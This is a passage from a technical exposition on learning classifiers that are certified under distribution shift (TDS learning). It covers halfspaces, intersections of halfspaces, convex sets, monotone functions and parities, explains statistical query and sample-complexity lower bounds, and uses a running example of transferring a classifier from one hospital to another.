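This method's weakness is that the region can be much larger than the disagreement between any two halfspaces. In 100 dimensions, two given halfspaces at an angle of 0.01 radians disagree on about 0.3% of Gaussian inputs. But a Gaussian input in 100 dimensions is about 10 units long, so the region contains roughly all inputs within 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 of the hyperplane, which is about 8% of all inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, the two halfspaces still disagree on about 0.3% of inputs, but the region contains about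 68%.

The disagreement region grows with dimension because a halfspace can tilt in more directions, and each tilt changes the labels of different inputs. But the true rule is only one of these halfspaces. The angle test avoids the problem by bounding each halfspace's disagreement separately, rather than counting every input on which any of them disagrees.

Active learning researchers call the ratio of the region's probability to the disagreement that defines it the disagreement coefficient. It is about 25 in the 100-dimensional example and grows like √d. With perfect labels, a learner can compensate by finding the direction more precisely. Klivans and colleagues prove that about (d/ε)^(3/2) labelled and d/ε + 1/ε² unlabelled inputs are enough. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are about 32,000 and 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. With noisy labels, the angle may stay roughly proportional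 to the noise however many labels the learner has, and the region can then be too large to be useful.

### When the labels reveal no direction

A general halfspace is bounded by a hyperplane at some distance τ from the origin. Suppose d = 100 and τ = √d = 10. A Gaussian input lies beyond the hyperplane with probability below 10⁻²³, so every training label will be −1. A learner can infer from these labels that the hyperplane is far away, but not which direction it lies in.

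In 100 dimensions, the disagreement region then contains almost half of all Gaussian inputs, although any two halfspaces with τ = 10 agree on all but a fraction 10⁻²² of them. This is because almost half of the inputs are at least 10 units long, and each of those is on the positive side of the halfspace with τ = 10 whose normal vector points straight at it. The region test would therefore reject even if the distribution had not shifted. To avoid this, the learner would need a number of labels exponential in d.

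Always predicting −1 makes almost no errors at hospital A, but hospital B's patients could all lie on the positive side of the hyperplane. Klivans and colleagues therefore distinguish two cases, according to whether the rarer label's frequency in the training sample is above or below a fixed power of ε.

If the rarer label is common enough, the learner can locate the hyperplane by averaging y·x, the product of label and input, over the training sample. In directions perpendicular to v, positive and negative contributions cancel. Along v, the average is positive and at least proportional to the frequency of the rarer label. The average therefore points in nearly the same direction as v, and the learner picks the offset that best fits the labels. A polynomial number of examples is enough to estimate the direction and offset as precisely as the region test requires.

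If nearly all the labels are the same, say −1, the learner outputs −1 for every input. To certify this classifier, it must show that few test inputs lie beyond a distant hyperplane of unknown direction. It does so by matching moments.

### Thin tails from matched moments

For any direction v, distance τ and even number k,

Pr[ |v·x| ≥ τ ] ≤ E[(v·x)^k] / τ^k.

Since (v·x)^k is a polynomial of degree k, matching the test sample's moments to the Gaussian's up to degree k keeps the sample average of (v·x)^k close to its Gaussian value in every direction v at once. That value is 3 for k = 4 and 105 for k = 8.

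If the hyperplane is at least 5 units from the origin, a fourth moment of 3 limits the inputs beyond it to 3/5⁴, or 0.48%, and an eighth moment of 105 limits them to 105/5⁸, or 0.027%. Under the Gaussian, only about 6 inputs in 10 million are that far out in either direction, but the certificate only needs a bound below ε.

The training labels have to show that the hyperplane is this far away. If it were within 5 units, a sample of 20 million would contain about six positive labels on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. A sample of 200,000 negative labels can show a distance of only about 4, where the fourth moment gives a bound of 1.2% and the eighth gives 0.16%.

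Using higher moments can therefore make up for having few labels, but there are many more of them to check. In 100 dimensions, there are 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and 352 billion up to degree 8. But a learner that used only second moments would need a distance of 10 to certify an error of 1%, and it couldn't establish that distance with any realistic training set.

The k-th moment of a Gaussian coordinate is at most k^(k/2), so the bound is at most (√k/τ)^k. If τ is at least 2√k, this is at most 2^(−k), so a degree of about log₂(1/ε) is enough. A Gaussian point lies beyond such a hyperplane with probability roughly a fixed power of ε, so a polynomial number of labels is enough to distinguish the two cases. Only the moment test takes more than polynomial time, and the total running time is d^O(log 1/ε).

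Halving ε adds a constant to the exponent with this algorithm but roughly quadruples it with the general moment-matching learner. The general learner must approximate the jump between labels even when the jump lies in the middle of the data. With this algorithm, the jump is far out in the tail, where a crude bound is enough.

The faster algorithm needs perfect labels. For general halfspaces with noisy labels, Stavropoulos notes a wide gap between the algorithm's running time of d^Õ(1/ε²) and the only known lower bound under the usual guarantee, whose exponent is about log(1/ε). In ordinary agnostic learning, statistical query algorithms have a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²), but only if they must achieve error opt + ε. Learners allowed error (1 + μ)opt + ε, for any constant μ > 0, can run in polynomial time. Without shift, the TDS guarantee is 3opt + ε, so the d^Ω(1/ε²) bound does not apply.

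### The statistical query lower bound

In the statistical query model, an algorithm chooses a function q with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number within some tolerance φ of q's average under the distribution. It never sees individual examples, but it can use earlier answers to choose its next query. About 1/φ² examples are enough to answer one query, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large sample.

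The model covers gradient descent, moment tests and most other common methods. One exception is Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations exactly. A lower bound in this model is therefore strong evidence that a problem is hard, but does not rule out every algorithm.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, proved such a bound for general halfspaces with perfect labels. The learner sees its training examples directly, but has only query access to the test distribution. Unless it makes a number of queries exponential in some power of d, it needs a tolerance of at most

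d^−Ω( log(1/ε) / log log(1/ε) ).

The exponent matches that of the algorithm up to the log log factor.

The proof starts from biased halfspace detection, the problem of distinguishing a standard Gaussian from any distribution that puts far too much probability on some distant halfspace. In the version used here, the halfspace has probability at least 10ε under the unknown distribution but at most 1/(100m) under the Gaussian, where m is the number of training examples. A TDS learner can solve this problem.

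1. Draw m Gaussian inputs and label all of them −1.
2. Run the TDS learner with these as training data and the unknown distribution as the test distribution.
3. If the learner rejects, answer "not Gaussian".
4. If it accepts, use one more query to estimate how often its classifier outputs +1. Answer "not Gaussian" if the estimate is above 4ε, and "Gaussian" otherwise.

If the unknown distribution is Gaussian, the learner should accept. The training labels fit a halfspace so distant that it contains almost no Gaussian inputs, so the learner's classifier must almost always output −1, and the final answer is "Gaussian".

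Now suppose the distribution has a hidden halfspace whose probability is at least 10ε. With probability at least 99%, none of the m training inputs lies in it, so the training labels are the same as if this halfspace had produced them. Soundness therefore requires the learner to reject or to output a classifier that is accurate for the hidden halfspace. Such a classifier outputs +1 on at least a 9ε fraction of the inputs, which the final query detects.

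To show that detection is hard, Klivans and colleagues start with a Gaussian on the line and move a probability of 13ε from just above 0 to the point ln(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸, this places about one input in 8 million at 18.4, although a Gaussian reaches that far with probability below 10⁻⁷⁵. The fourth moment rises only from 3 to about 3.015. They then replace this distribution with one on finitely many points and adjust the probabilities so that the low-degree moments match the Gaussian's exactly. The distant point keeps at least 90% of its probability. The number of matching moments is proportional to log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε).

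They then use this distribution along one random direction in d-dimensional space and leave the inputs Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. An algorithm has to choose its queries without knowing the random direction. In high dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to any direction a query singles out, so the query mostly detects differences in low-degree moments, which here match the Gaussian's. Diakonikolas, Kane, Ren and Sun turned this intuition into a general theorem in 2023, showing that the required tolerance shrinks roughly like d^−Ω(k) when k moments match.

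The bound holds only for sufficiently small ε, with d set to ε^(−1/4), so it implies little about, for example, a certificate with ε = 1%. In the example with ε = 10⁻⁸, d would be 100 and the displaced inputs would be about 21 units long instead of the usual 10, so a single query about length, with a tolerance of a few parts in 100 million, would detect them. They go undetected only when d is so large that ordinary inputs vary more in length. Because the theorem ties d to ε, it also leaves open whether some algorithm's running time could be polynomial in d but grow faster than any polynomial in 1/ε.

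### Balanced labels

In the reduction, all the training labels are the same. Klivans and colleagues exclude this case with a balance condition, which requires each label to have probability at least ε under the training distribution. For Gaussian inputs and ε = 1%, the hyperplane must then be within 2.33 units of the origin. The learner can always locate the hyperplane and run the region test, so it doesn't need high-degree moments and takes only polynomial time. The minimum probability could also be any fixed power of ε, though the polynomial would be larger.

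Hospital A can check balance by counting its labels, but it cannot check whether λ is small. The balance condition requires no assumption about hospital B.

Balance is harder to achieve for rare diseases. If one in 100,000 of A's patients has a disease, A needs several hundred thousand records to see a few cases, and many more to locate the hyperplane accurately. With fewer records, a classifier that calls everyone healthy can look almost perfect at A. Certifying it for B would then require the slower moment test, because B may treat many of the patients A rarely sees.

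## What changes for intersections of halfspaces and other convex sets?

Many medical rules combine several conditions. A doctor might prescribe a drug only if one weighted score of a patient's measurements is high enough and two other scores are low enough. Each condition defines a halfspace, so the patients who meet all the conditions in a rule with k of them form an intersection of k halfspaces.

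Intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn even without distribution shift. For arbitrary inputs, linear programming learns a single halfspace in polynomial time, but every known algorithm for an intersection of two took time exponential in the dimension d until *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the exponent to roughly √d. Gaussian inputs make the problem much easier, but the best known running time for k halfspaces is still (dk/ε)^O(k) when k is small. Klivans and colleagues (2024) called finding an algorithm whose running time is also polynomial in k a notorious open problem.

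Distribution shift adds another difficulty, because the training labels may reveal some of the k directions clearly and others not at all. Suppose the drug is right for patients with a high score unless their potassium is extremely low, and no patient at hospital A has had potassium that low. Even if A's labels are evenly split, a classifier that ignores potassium is perfect on A's patients. An ordinary learner can safely drop the potassium condition, but a TDS learner has to show that few of hospital B's patients have potassium that low.

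### A list of candidates

Klivans and colleagues start with homogeneous halfspaces, Gaussian training inputs and perfect labels. They also require balance, meaning that each label has probability at least ε in training. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. From the training data, find a k-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the k normal vectors, which are the vectors perpendicular to the hyperplanes.
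2. Lay a fine grid over the directions in this subspace. For each grid direction, use the angle test for single halfspaces to check that all halfspaces at a small angle to it agree with it on most of the test sample. Reject if any check fails.
3. Form every intersection of up to k halfspaces with directions from the grid. Keep those that mislabel at most a fraction ε/5 of the training sample.
4. Reject if any two of the remaining candidates disagree on more than a fraction ε/2 of the test sample. Otherwise accept, and output any candidate.

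One way to carry out step 1 is to measure the variance of the positive examples in each direction. Suppose an input is positive when x₁ and x₂ are both at least zero. Among positive inputs, x₁ and x₂ each have variance 0.36 instead of 1, while every other coordinate still has variance 1. The two directions with the smallest variance therefore span the right subspace.

This method comes from a 2010 paper by Vempala. Klivans and colleagues found that its analysis lacked a bound on the variance in directions only partly aligned with a normal vector. If two normal vectors are close together, for example, the variance hardly drops along the direction that separates them. Klivans and colleagues supplied a bound, but with it the method takes time exponential in a power of k/ε. They avoid this exponential dependence by assuming that the intersection is non-degenerate. For two halfspaces, this holds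 if the normal vectors are identical or far apart. Another algorithm by Vempala doesn't need this assumption and takes time (dk/ε)^O(k).

The list of candidates grows quickly with k. With a grid spacing of 0.01 radians, two halfspaces give 628 directions and about 200,000 pairs, while three give about 126,000 directions and more than 300 trillion triples. In general, the list has (k/ε)^O(k²) members.

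### Why every candidate is safe

Let ε be 8%. Each true normal vector is close to one in the grid, so some intersection f in step 3 has hyperplanes that nearly match the true ones. This f makes few training errors, so it stays on the list. On the test sample, f and the true rule can disagree only where one of the k pairs of matching halfspaces disagrees. The angle test limits each pair's disagreement to 2%/k of the sample, so f is wrong on at most 2% of it.

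The algorithm cannot identify which candidate is f, but it doesn't need to. After step 4, every candidate disagrees with f on at most 4% of the test sample. Allowing another 2% for the difference between the sample and the distribution, every candidate is wrong on at most 6% of the distribution.

If there is no shift, the algorithm should accept. Each candidate is wrong on at most about 1.6% of the training inputs, so any two candidates disagree on at most about 3.2% of inputs, which is below the 4% limit.

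Step 4 computes the discrepancy distance by brute force, which is feasible only because the training labels have reduced the class of all intersections to a finite list. The test sample can be fairly small, on the order of dk²/ε² inputs up to logarithmic factors, because the sample size needed to check all pairs grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs.

### Hyperplanes away from the origin

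General halfspaces need a second grid, for the offsets, and they make step 1 harder. If a hyperplane is 3 units from the origin and cuts off only the tail beyond it, the variance of the positive examples along its normal vector is 0.987. At 5 units, the variance is only seven millionths below 1, and estimating it that precisely takes tens of billions of examples.

The algorithm therefore ignores hyperplanes beyond a distance of 3√log(10k/ε), which is about 7 for two halfspaces and ε = 10%. To justify this, it checks that the test sample's moments match the Gaussian's up to a degree of about log(10k/ε). If they do, each ignored halfspace excludes at most a fraction ε/(10k) of the test sample, as in the case of a single distant halfspace. Balance rules out the opposite case, in which a distant halfspace excludes almost everything.

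The table compares the running times.

| Task | Running time |
|---|---|
| Balanced, homogeneous | (dk/ε)^O(k) + d·(k/ε)^O(k²), or poly(d)·2^poly(k/ε) |
| Balanced, homogeneous, non-degenerate | poly(d)·(k/ε)^O(k²) |
| Balanced, general | d³·2^poly(k/ε) + d^O(log(k/ε))·(k/ε)^O(k²) |
| Any intersection, by moment matching | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²), or d^Õ(k³/ε³) since 2026 |
| Any intersection, without shift | (dk/ε)^O(k) or d^Õ(log k/ε²) |

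For a fixed number of homogeneous halfspaces, certification now takes time polynomial in d and 1/ε, close to the best known time for learning without shift. With two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the original moment-matching learner's running time has an exponent of about 6,400, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds that contain 2^poly(k/ε) are less practical than they look, because the exponent is about (k/ε)⁶, or 64 million in this example. Moment matching still has the advantage of tolerating noisy labels and not needing balance.

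### Two lower bounds

Klivans and colleagues also proved that some of these restrictions are necessary for algorithms that access the test distribution only through statistical queries, which return estimated averages.

Their first bound concerns intersections of two homogeneous halfspaces without assuming balance. A single homogeneous halfspace always contains half of all Gaussian inputs, but two that point in nearly opposite directions overlap only in a thin wedge. If the wedge's angle is two billionths of a radian, it contains about one Gaussian input in 3 billion, so a million training labels will almost certainly all be −1. But the wedge contains half of a hyperplane through the origin, and many of hospital B's patients could lie exactly on that hyperplane, for instance because one measurement is a fixed combination of the others.

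A TDS learner for this class could detect such a hidden hyperplane by the same reduction as for a single distant halfspace, with all training labels set to −1. If a noticeable fraction of the inputs lie on a hyperplane, either the wedge or its mirror image contains at least half of those points. Both regions are intersections of two homogeneous halfspaces, and both fit the training labels. The learner must therefore reject or predict +1 noticeably often, which it would not do on Gaussian inputs.

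Diakonikolas, Kane, Ren and Sun showed in 2023 that detecting a hidden hyperplane is hard for statistical query algorithms. The required power of d grows without limit as the fraction of inputs on the hyperplane shrinks, so no such TDS learner can run in time polynomial in d with the same exponent for every ε. Under the balance condition, the covering algorithm avoids this growth in the exponent for any fixed number of homogeneous halfspaces.

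For intersections of general halfspaces, balanced training labels are not enough. In the hard case, one halfspace passes through the origin and splits the training labels evenly. The other halfspace's hyperplane is perpendicular to the first's and so far from the origin that it excludes almost no Gaussian inputs. As in the lower bound for a single halfspace, the test distribution matches the Gaussian's low-degree moments but puts too many inputs beyond the distant hyperplane.

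These displaced inputs affect the labels only if the first halfspace would label them +1. The proof therefore runs the learner twice, the second time with the first halfspace reversed. In at least one run, the first halfspace labels at least half of the displaced inputs +1, so only the hidden condition makes those inputs negative. The learner must then reject, or its classifier must predict +1 on noticeably fewer than half the inputs.

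The resulting bound is the same as for a single unbalanced halfspace, and it holds even if each label has probability at least one third. For a fixed number of non-degenerate halfspaces, its exponent matches the covering algorithm's up to a log log factor.

A similar exponent appears in a related model, PUI learning. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) shows that, with a Gaussian reference distribution, intersections of k halfspaces can be learned in time d^Θ(log(k/ε)), and that statistical query algorithms need this much time. If an intersection excludes a fraction ε of Gaussian inputs, one of its halfspaces must exclude at least ε/k. That halfspace's hyperplane lies within about √log(k/ε) of the origin, and any distribution confined to one side of it differs clearly from the Gaussian in one of its first O(log(k/ε)) moments.

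### Counting points near the boundary

The second lower bound also assumes that the learner has at most d^(log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε)) training examples. With many more examples, a learner could detect more distant hyperplanes, and a cruder test would be enough for those it still missed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this idea to make testing very efficient, but their method needs a lot of resources for training.

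The learner first finds an intersection f̂ with extremely low training error. The test then needs only k + 1 numbers from B's unlabelled data.

- For each of f̂'s k hyperplanes, it computes the fraction of test inputs within a small distance ρ, and rejects if this is above a limit proportional to ρ.
- It computes the largest average of (v·x)² over all directions v, and rejects if this is above a fixed limit. This ensures that few inputs lie far from the origin in the directions that matter.

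The test works because two balanced intersections that nearly agree on Gaussian inputs can differ only at points near the boundary of f̂ or far from the origin. Suppose f̂ and the true rule f disagree at a point x more than ρ from f̂'s boundary. Then f̂ gives the same label to every point in the ball of radius ρ around x. If f gives x's true label to a reasonable share of that ball, the two rules disagree on that share. Unless x is far from the origin, the share has enough Gaussian probability to contradict the low training error.

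It remains to show that f gives x's true label to a reasonable share of the ball.

- If x is outside the true intersection, some hyperplane separates it from the intersection, because the intersection is convex. At least half of the ball is on x's side of that hyperplane and has the same label as x.
- If x is inside, balance guarantees that the intersection also contains a ball of moderate size not too far from the origin. By convexity, it contains every line segment from x to that ball. These segments form a cone with its tip at x, which fills part of the small ball around x.

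The second case would fail for the thin wedge, which contains no ball of moderate size near the origin, but balance excludes the wedge.

The argument applies to each point separately, so it holds for every test distribution. Each of B's patients either lies in one of the two regions that the test measures or receives the correct label.

### The cost of training

Testing takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, but training takes poly(d)·2^O(k⁵/ε). For example, suppose we want a certificate with an error of a few percent for two halfspaces. Then f and f̂ depend on at most four directions. If the average squared coordinate is 1 in each, the average squared length along them is 4, so at most 4/20² = 1% of test inputs lie more than 20 units from the origin in these directions. The learner therefore has to rule out disagreements up to a distance of 20. But a ball of radius 0.01 at that distance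 contains fewer than one Gaussian input in 10^95, and the training error has to be even smaller, which no hospital could achieve or verify.

Matching higher moments reduces the training time. If the test also matches moments up to degree 8, at most 1% of inputs lie beyond about 4.6 units. A ball of radius 0.01 at that distance contains about four Gaussian inputs in 100 trillion, which is tiny but far more than before. In general, matching moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε) reduces the training time to poly(d)·(k/ε)^O(k³) but raises the testing time to (dk)^O(log(1/ε)).

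Because training must be so accurate, the moment test also tolerates almost no label noise. Its error bound contains λ^(1/(12k)), where λ is the joint error, multiplied by a power of k/ε. For two halfspaces and a λ of one in a million, λ^(1/24) is already 0.56, so the certificate is worthless. The Chow-matching tester can handle a λ of order ε, but takes far longer to run.

Part of this weakness comes from the training algorithm, whose error can be as large as k·opt^(1/12), where opt is the error of the best intersection. The test works with any proper learner for intersections, and *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives one whose error is at most opt plus a small amount. Like the covering algorithm, this learner finds a low-dimensional subspace and searches a list of intersections within it. Using it for training would improve the power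 of λ to about 1/k.

As with Chow matching, a company can train the classifier and the hospital can test it. But here the hospital needs to know the classifier's hyperplanes, so black-box access is not enough.

### Universal learners

Universal TDS learners apply the idea of a universal tester to distribution shift. They must accept with high probability whenever the test marginal belongs to a chosen family, and they must still be sound for every test distribution.

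The boundary-proximity learner is universal when it uses the cheap second-moment check. Its family contains every distribution that satisfies two conditions in each direction v, for some fixed constant C:

- the average of (v·x)⁴ is at most C
- the density of v·x is at most C everywhere.

The first condition limits the number of distant inputs, and the second prevents too many inputs from crowding around a hyperplane.

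These conditions allow distributions with several modes. Suppose B treats two groups of patients, and one measurement is centred on −2 in one group and on +2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Its variance is 5 instead of 1 and its fourth moment is 43 instead of 3, so a moment-matching test rejects, but the proximity learner accepts if its designers set C to 50. The conditions also allow heavy tails. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for data with outliers, has a fourth moment of 25 but an infinite sixth moment.

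Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that no efficient agnostic learner is known for such heavy-tailed and multimodal distributions, even without shift. A universal TDS learner can handle them because it trains on Gaussian inputs alone and only has to check B's inputs.

Yes-or-no measurements violate the density condition, since half the patients may share the same value. The learner can still accept such data if few patients lie near the classifier's hyperplanes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. With a larger C, the theorem covers more hospitals, but the strips around the hyperplanes must be narrower and the training error even lower.

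### Convex sets that depend on few directions

Some rules have curved boundaries. For example, a treatment might be right for patients whose two risk scores lie inside an oval. An oval is convex, but its boundary isn't made of finitely many hyperplanes that a tester could check. TDS learning takes exponential time for convex sets that can depend on every direction, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues give efficient learners for balanced convex sets that depend on only k directions.

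Training finds a subspace V close to the k relevant directions and a classifier f̂ that depends only on an input's projection onto V. The grid tester then works as follows.

1. Reject if the average of (v·x)² is too large in some direction v.
2. Project the test inputs onto V, and reject if too many land outside a large cube around the origin.
3. Divide the cube into small cells. Reject if any cell contains more than 2μ times its Gaussian probability, where μ is the largest ratio between a test density in the chosen family and the Gaussian density within the cube.

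If the test sample passes, any region made up of whole cells contains at most 2μ times its Gaussian probability. The region where f̂ and the true rule disagree consists almost entirely of whole cells. The cells that lie entirely inside it have small total Gaussian probability because f̂ has low training error. The other cells that overlap it cross the boundary of one of the two rules. Their total Gaussian probability is also small, because the Gaussian probability within distance ρ of a convex set's boundary is at most ρ times a polynomial in k, and f̂'s boundary satisfies a similar bound.

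The subspace V only approximates the true subspace, but the error has little effect. Projecting an input onto V instead of the true subspace moves it by a small fraction of its length, so its label can change only if it is near the boundary or very far from the origin.

Dividing a cube that extends 4 units each way into cells of side 0.05 gives 25,600 cells for k = 2 and more than 100 billion for k = 5. If Gaussian test inputs are the only ones the tester is required to accept, testing takes time poly(d)·(k/ε)^O(k) and training takes poly(d)·2^poly(k/ε) when the balance is fixed. The power of d in the grid tester's running time does not grow with k, whereas it does for the Chow-matching tester.

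The grid tester can also be universal, but a wider family has a larger μ and so requires more accurate training. In two dimensions, suppose a test density may be as high as 0.05 at a distance of 4 from the origin. The Gaussian density there is about 0.00005, so μ is more than 900. To keep the disagreement in such cells below 1% at B, the learner needs a disagreement of about five in a million at A. The table shows the resources needed for several families, omitting a factor polynomial in d and again treating the balance as fixed.

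| Test distributions it must accept | Training time | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 2^poly(k/ε) | (k/ε)^O(k) |
| Isotropic log-concave and sub-Gaussian | 2^poly(1/ε^k) | (k/ε)^O(k²) |
| All isotropic log-concave | 2^(2^O(k² log²(1/ε))) | k^O(k³ log²(1/ε)) |
| Bounded fourth moments and k-dimensional densities | 2^(2^O(k²/ε)) | k^O(k³/ε²) |

(Chandrasekaran and colleagues print a minus sign in the inner exponents of the last two training times, but their proof gives the doubly exponential cost shown here.)

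For the widest family, with k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the training time is about 2 to the power of a trillion, ignoring constants. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider the result interesting regardless of computing time, because it shows that a close enough fit to Gaussian data can guarantee low error on populations with heavy tails or several modes.

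## Which classes can be learned but not certified?

The rules certified so far are fairly simple, with few hyperplanes, few relevant directions, or a small tree or circuit. For two much richer classes, certification needs a number of samples exponential in the dimension d, even though ordinary learning is faster.

The first class is the monotone functions on the hypercube, whose label never drops when an entry of the input increases. For example, if each entry records whether a patient has a particular risk factor and the label +1 means "treat", a patient labeled +1 would still be labeled +1 with an additional risk factor. The second class is the indicators of convex sets, which label every point in a convex set +1 and every other point −1.

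Without distribution shift, monotone functions can be learned under uniform inputs and convex sets under Gaussian inputs, both in time 2^Õ(√d) for a fixed accuracy. For monotone functions, this works because few entries of a typical input would change the label if flipped alone. With 1,000 entries, the average is at most about 25. Polynomials of degree about √d therefore approximate these functions well on average, and a learner can fit one to the labels.

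Klivans and colleagues proved that certification requires far more samples. If ε and δ are at most 0.1 and d is large enough, any TDS learner for either class needs at least 2^(0.04d) training samples or 2^(0.04d) test samples, even when one rule labels both sources perfectly. At d = 1,000, this is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion samples. More computing power does not help because the bound is on the amount of data, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

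The gap between √d and d appears only in high dimensions. At d = 1,000, 2^√d is about 3 billion, but the known learners take many more steps than that because their exponents also include logarithms and a power of 1/ε.

### A hidden list of patients

The proof for monotone functions compares two situations that produce almost identical data. In an example with d = 1,000, the learner has 2^40 training and 2^40 test samples. The training inputs are uniform in both situations.

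In the first situation there is no shift, and the true rule labels every record −1. In the second, each of hospital B's patients is a random draw from a list of 2^100 records, which were themselves drawn uniformly at random. The true rule labels a patient +1 if they have all the risk factors of at least one record on the list. This rule is monotone, because adding risk factors never changes a +1 to a −1. It labels all of B's patients +1, since each patient's own record is on the list.

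1. The test samples look the same. The chance that 2^40 draws from a list of 2^100 records include a repeat is below 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Without repeats, the draws look exactly like uniform records.
2. The training labels look the same. A training record fails to match a list record in a given entry only if the list record has that risk factor and the training record lacks it, which has probability 1/4. It therefore matches in all entries with probability (3/4)^1000, or about 2^(−415). There are 2^140 pairs of training and list records, so the chance of even one match is below 2^(−274). Almost certainly, every training label is −1.
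3. The learner therefore behaves the same way. In the first situation, with probability at least 0.8, it must accept and output a classifier that labels at least 90% of uniform records −1. A further patient from B also looks like a uniform record, so in the second situation the learner accepts about as often, and its classifier labels about 90% of B's patients −1. All of those labels are wrong, and soundness allows a failure like this with probability at most 0.1.

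The learner could assign +1 to the test records it has seen, but they make up less than 2^(−59) of the list. It could also reject, but then it would reject unshifted data too, which violates completeness.

For general d, Klivans and colleagues use a list of 2^(0.1d) records. With a different list size, the same argument improves on the constant 0.04 and shows that a trillion samples are too few for records with about 320 entries. Exponentially many samples are enough for monotone functions, however, because on the order of d·2^d training samples contain every possible record.

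Rubinfeld and Vasilyan had already used hidden lists to prove lower bounds on testable learning of the same two classes. In that setting, if there were no noise, the learner could detect its failure by checking its predictions against held-back labels. Hospital B has no labels to check against, so the argument also works for noise-free TDS learning.

### The same argument for convex sets

For convex sets, the list consists of Gaussian points, and the hidden rule is their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all of them. Every test point is in the hull, so its label is +1.

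To see that the training points are outside the hull, take a training point x and the hyperplane through x perpendicular to the line from the origin to x. If every list point is on the origin's side of this hyperplane, the whole hull is too, so x is outside it. A random list point is beyond the hyperplane with probability below 2^(−d/2), which is 2^(−500) for d = 1,000. With 2^140 pairs of a training point and a list point, the chance that any training point is in the hull is below 2^(−360). The training labels are again all −1, and the rest of the proof is the same. Klivans and colleagues use a slightly different set, which includes a large ball around the origin, and compare distances between points.

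These bounds also limit the polynomial methods described earlier. If all monotone functions had sandwiching polynomials of degree ℓ, the Chow-matching tester could certify them with d^O(ℓ) samples. The bounds therefore imply that ℓ must be at least of order d/log d, although a degree of about √d is enough to approximate these functions on average.

### What the bound does not rule out

The theorem shows that a learner with too few samples must fail on some worst-case test distribution, but that distribution may be unrealistic. For example, a random list of 2^100 records is not a plausible patient population.

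Suppose no record is more than μ times as likely at B as at A. A classifier with an error of ε/μ at A then has an error of at most ε at B, so an ordinary learner is enough if it can reach that accuracy. In the hard example, μ is about 2^900. A hospital would have to assume that μ is small, because it cannot confirm this from a moderate number of unlabelled records when a sample from the hidden list looks uniform.

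The hidden rule also takes a list of 2^100 records to describe, so the theorem does not apply to simpler subclasses. Small decision trees have efficient certificates whether or not they are monotone, and so do balanced convex sets that depend on only a few directions.

### Certification compared with ordinary learning

A TDS learner can serve as a PAC learner for the same training distribution. If its unlabelled inputs come from that distribution, it must accept and output an accurate classifier with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Certification is therefore at least as hard as noise-free learning without shift.

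Agnostic learning has no such fixed relation to noise-free TDS learning. The table compares running times, with ε fixed in the last two rows.

| Concept class | Training marginal | Noise-free TDS learning | Agnostic learning without shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) | about d^(1/ε²), conjectured |
| Parities | uniform on the hypercube | polynomial in d and 1/ε | 2^Ω(d/polylog d), conjectured |
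| Monotone functions | uniform on the hypercube | at least 2^(0.04d) | 2^Õ(√d) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | at least 2^(0.04d) | 2^Õ(√d) |

For halfspaces with ε = 1%, log₂(1/ε) is about 7 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so certification is much easier than agnostic learning. It is harder for monotone functions and convex sets. Klivans and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are incomparable. The difficulty in agnostic learning is that labels on familiar inputs may be wrong, whereas in noise-free TDS learning every label is correct but the inputs may be unfamiliar.

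Parities show how much trustworthy labels can help. A parity labels a string of 0s and 1s according to a hidden subset of its entries. The label is 1 if that subset contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2. Suppose the training inputs (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) have labels 1 and 0. Adding the two equations shows that (1,0,1) must have label 1. The input (1,0,0) is not a sum of training inputs, so its label could be either 0 or 1.

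A learner can therefore determine exactly which test inputs have known labels. It solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, counts the test inputs that are not sums of training inputs, and rejects if there are too many. Without shift there are few, because among any m + 1 inputs, at most d are not sums of the others. With d = 1,000 and 100,000 training inputs, at most 1% of new inputs have unknown labels on average. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states that solving m equations in d unknowns takes O(md²) time, or about 100 billion steps here. This certificate works for any training distribution on the hypercube. Klivans and colleagues obtain the same result from Kalai and Kanade's algorithm for PQ learning.

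This method fails when the training labels are noisy. A typical input with 1,000 entries is the sum of about 500 linearly independent training inputs. If each training label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the predicted label's chance of being correct exceeds 50% by less than 10^(−48).

### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

The lower bounds for monotone functions and convex sets are unconditional. The conjectured entries in the table depend on other evidence, which for halfspaces includes the statistical query bounds described earlier and proofs based on cryptography.

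The cryptographic proofs use Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer when each equation has a small random error. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) proves a nearly optimal lower bound for agnostically learning halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, assuming that LWE has no subexponential-time algorithm. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) derives a similar bound from problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness result to halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin.

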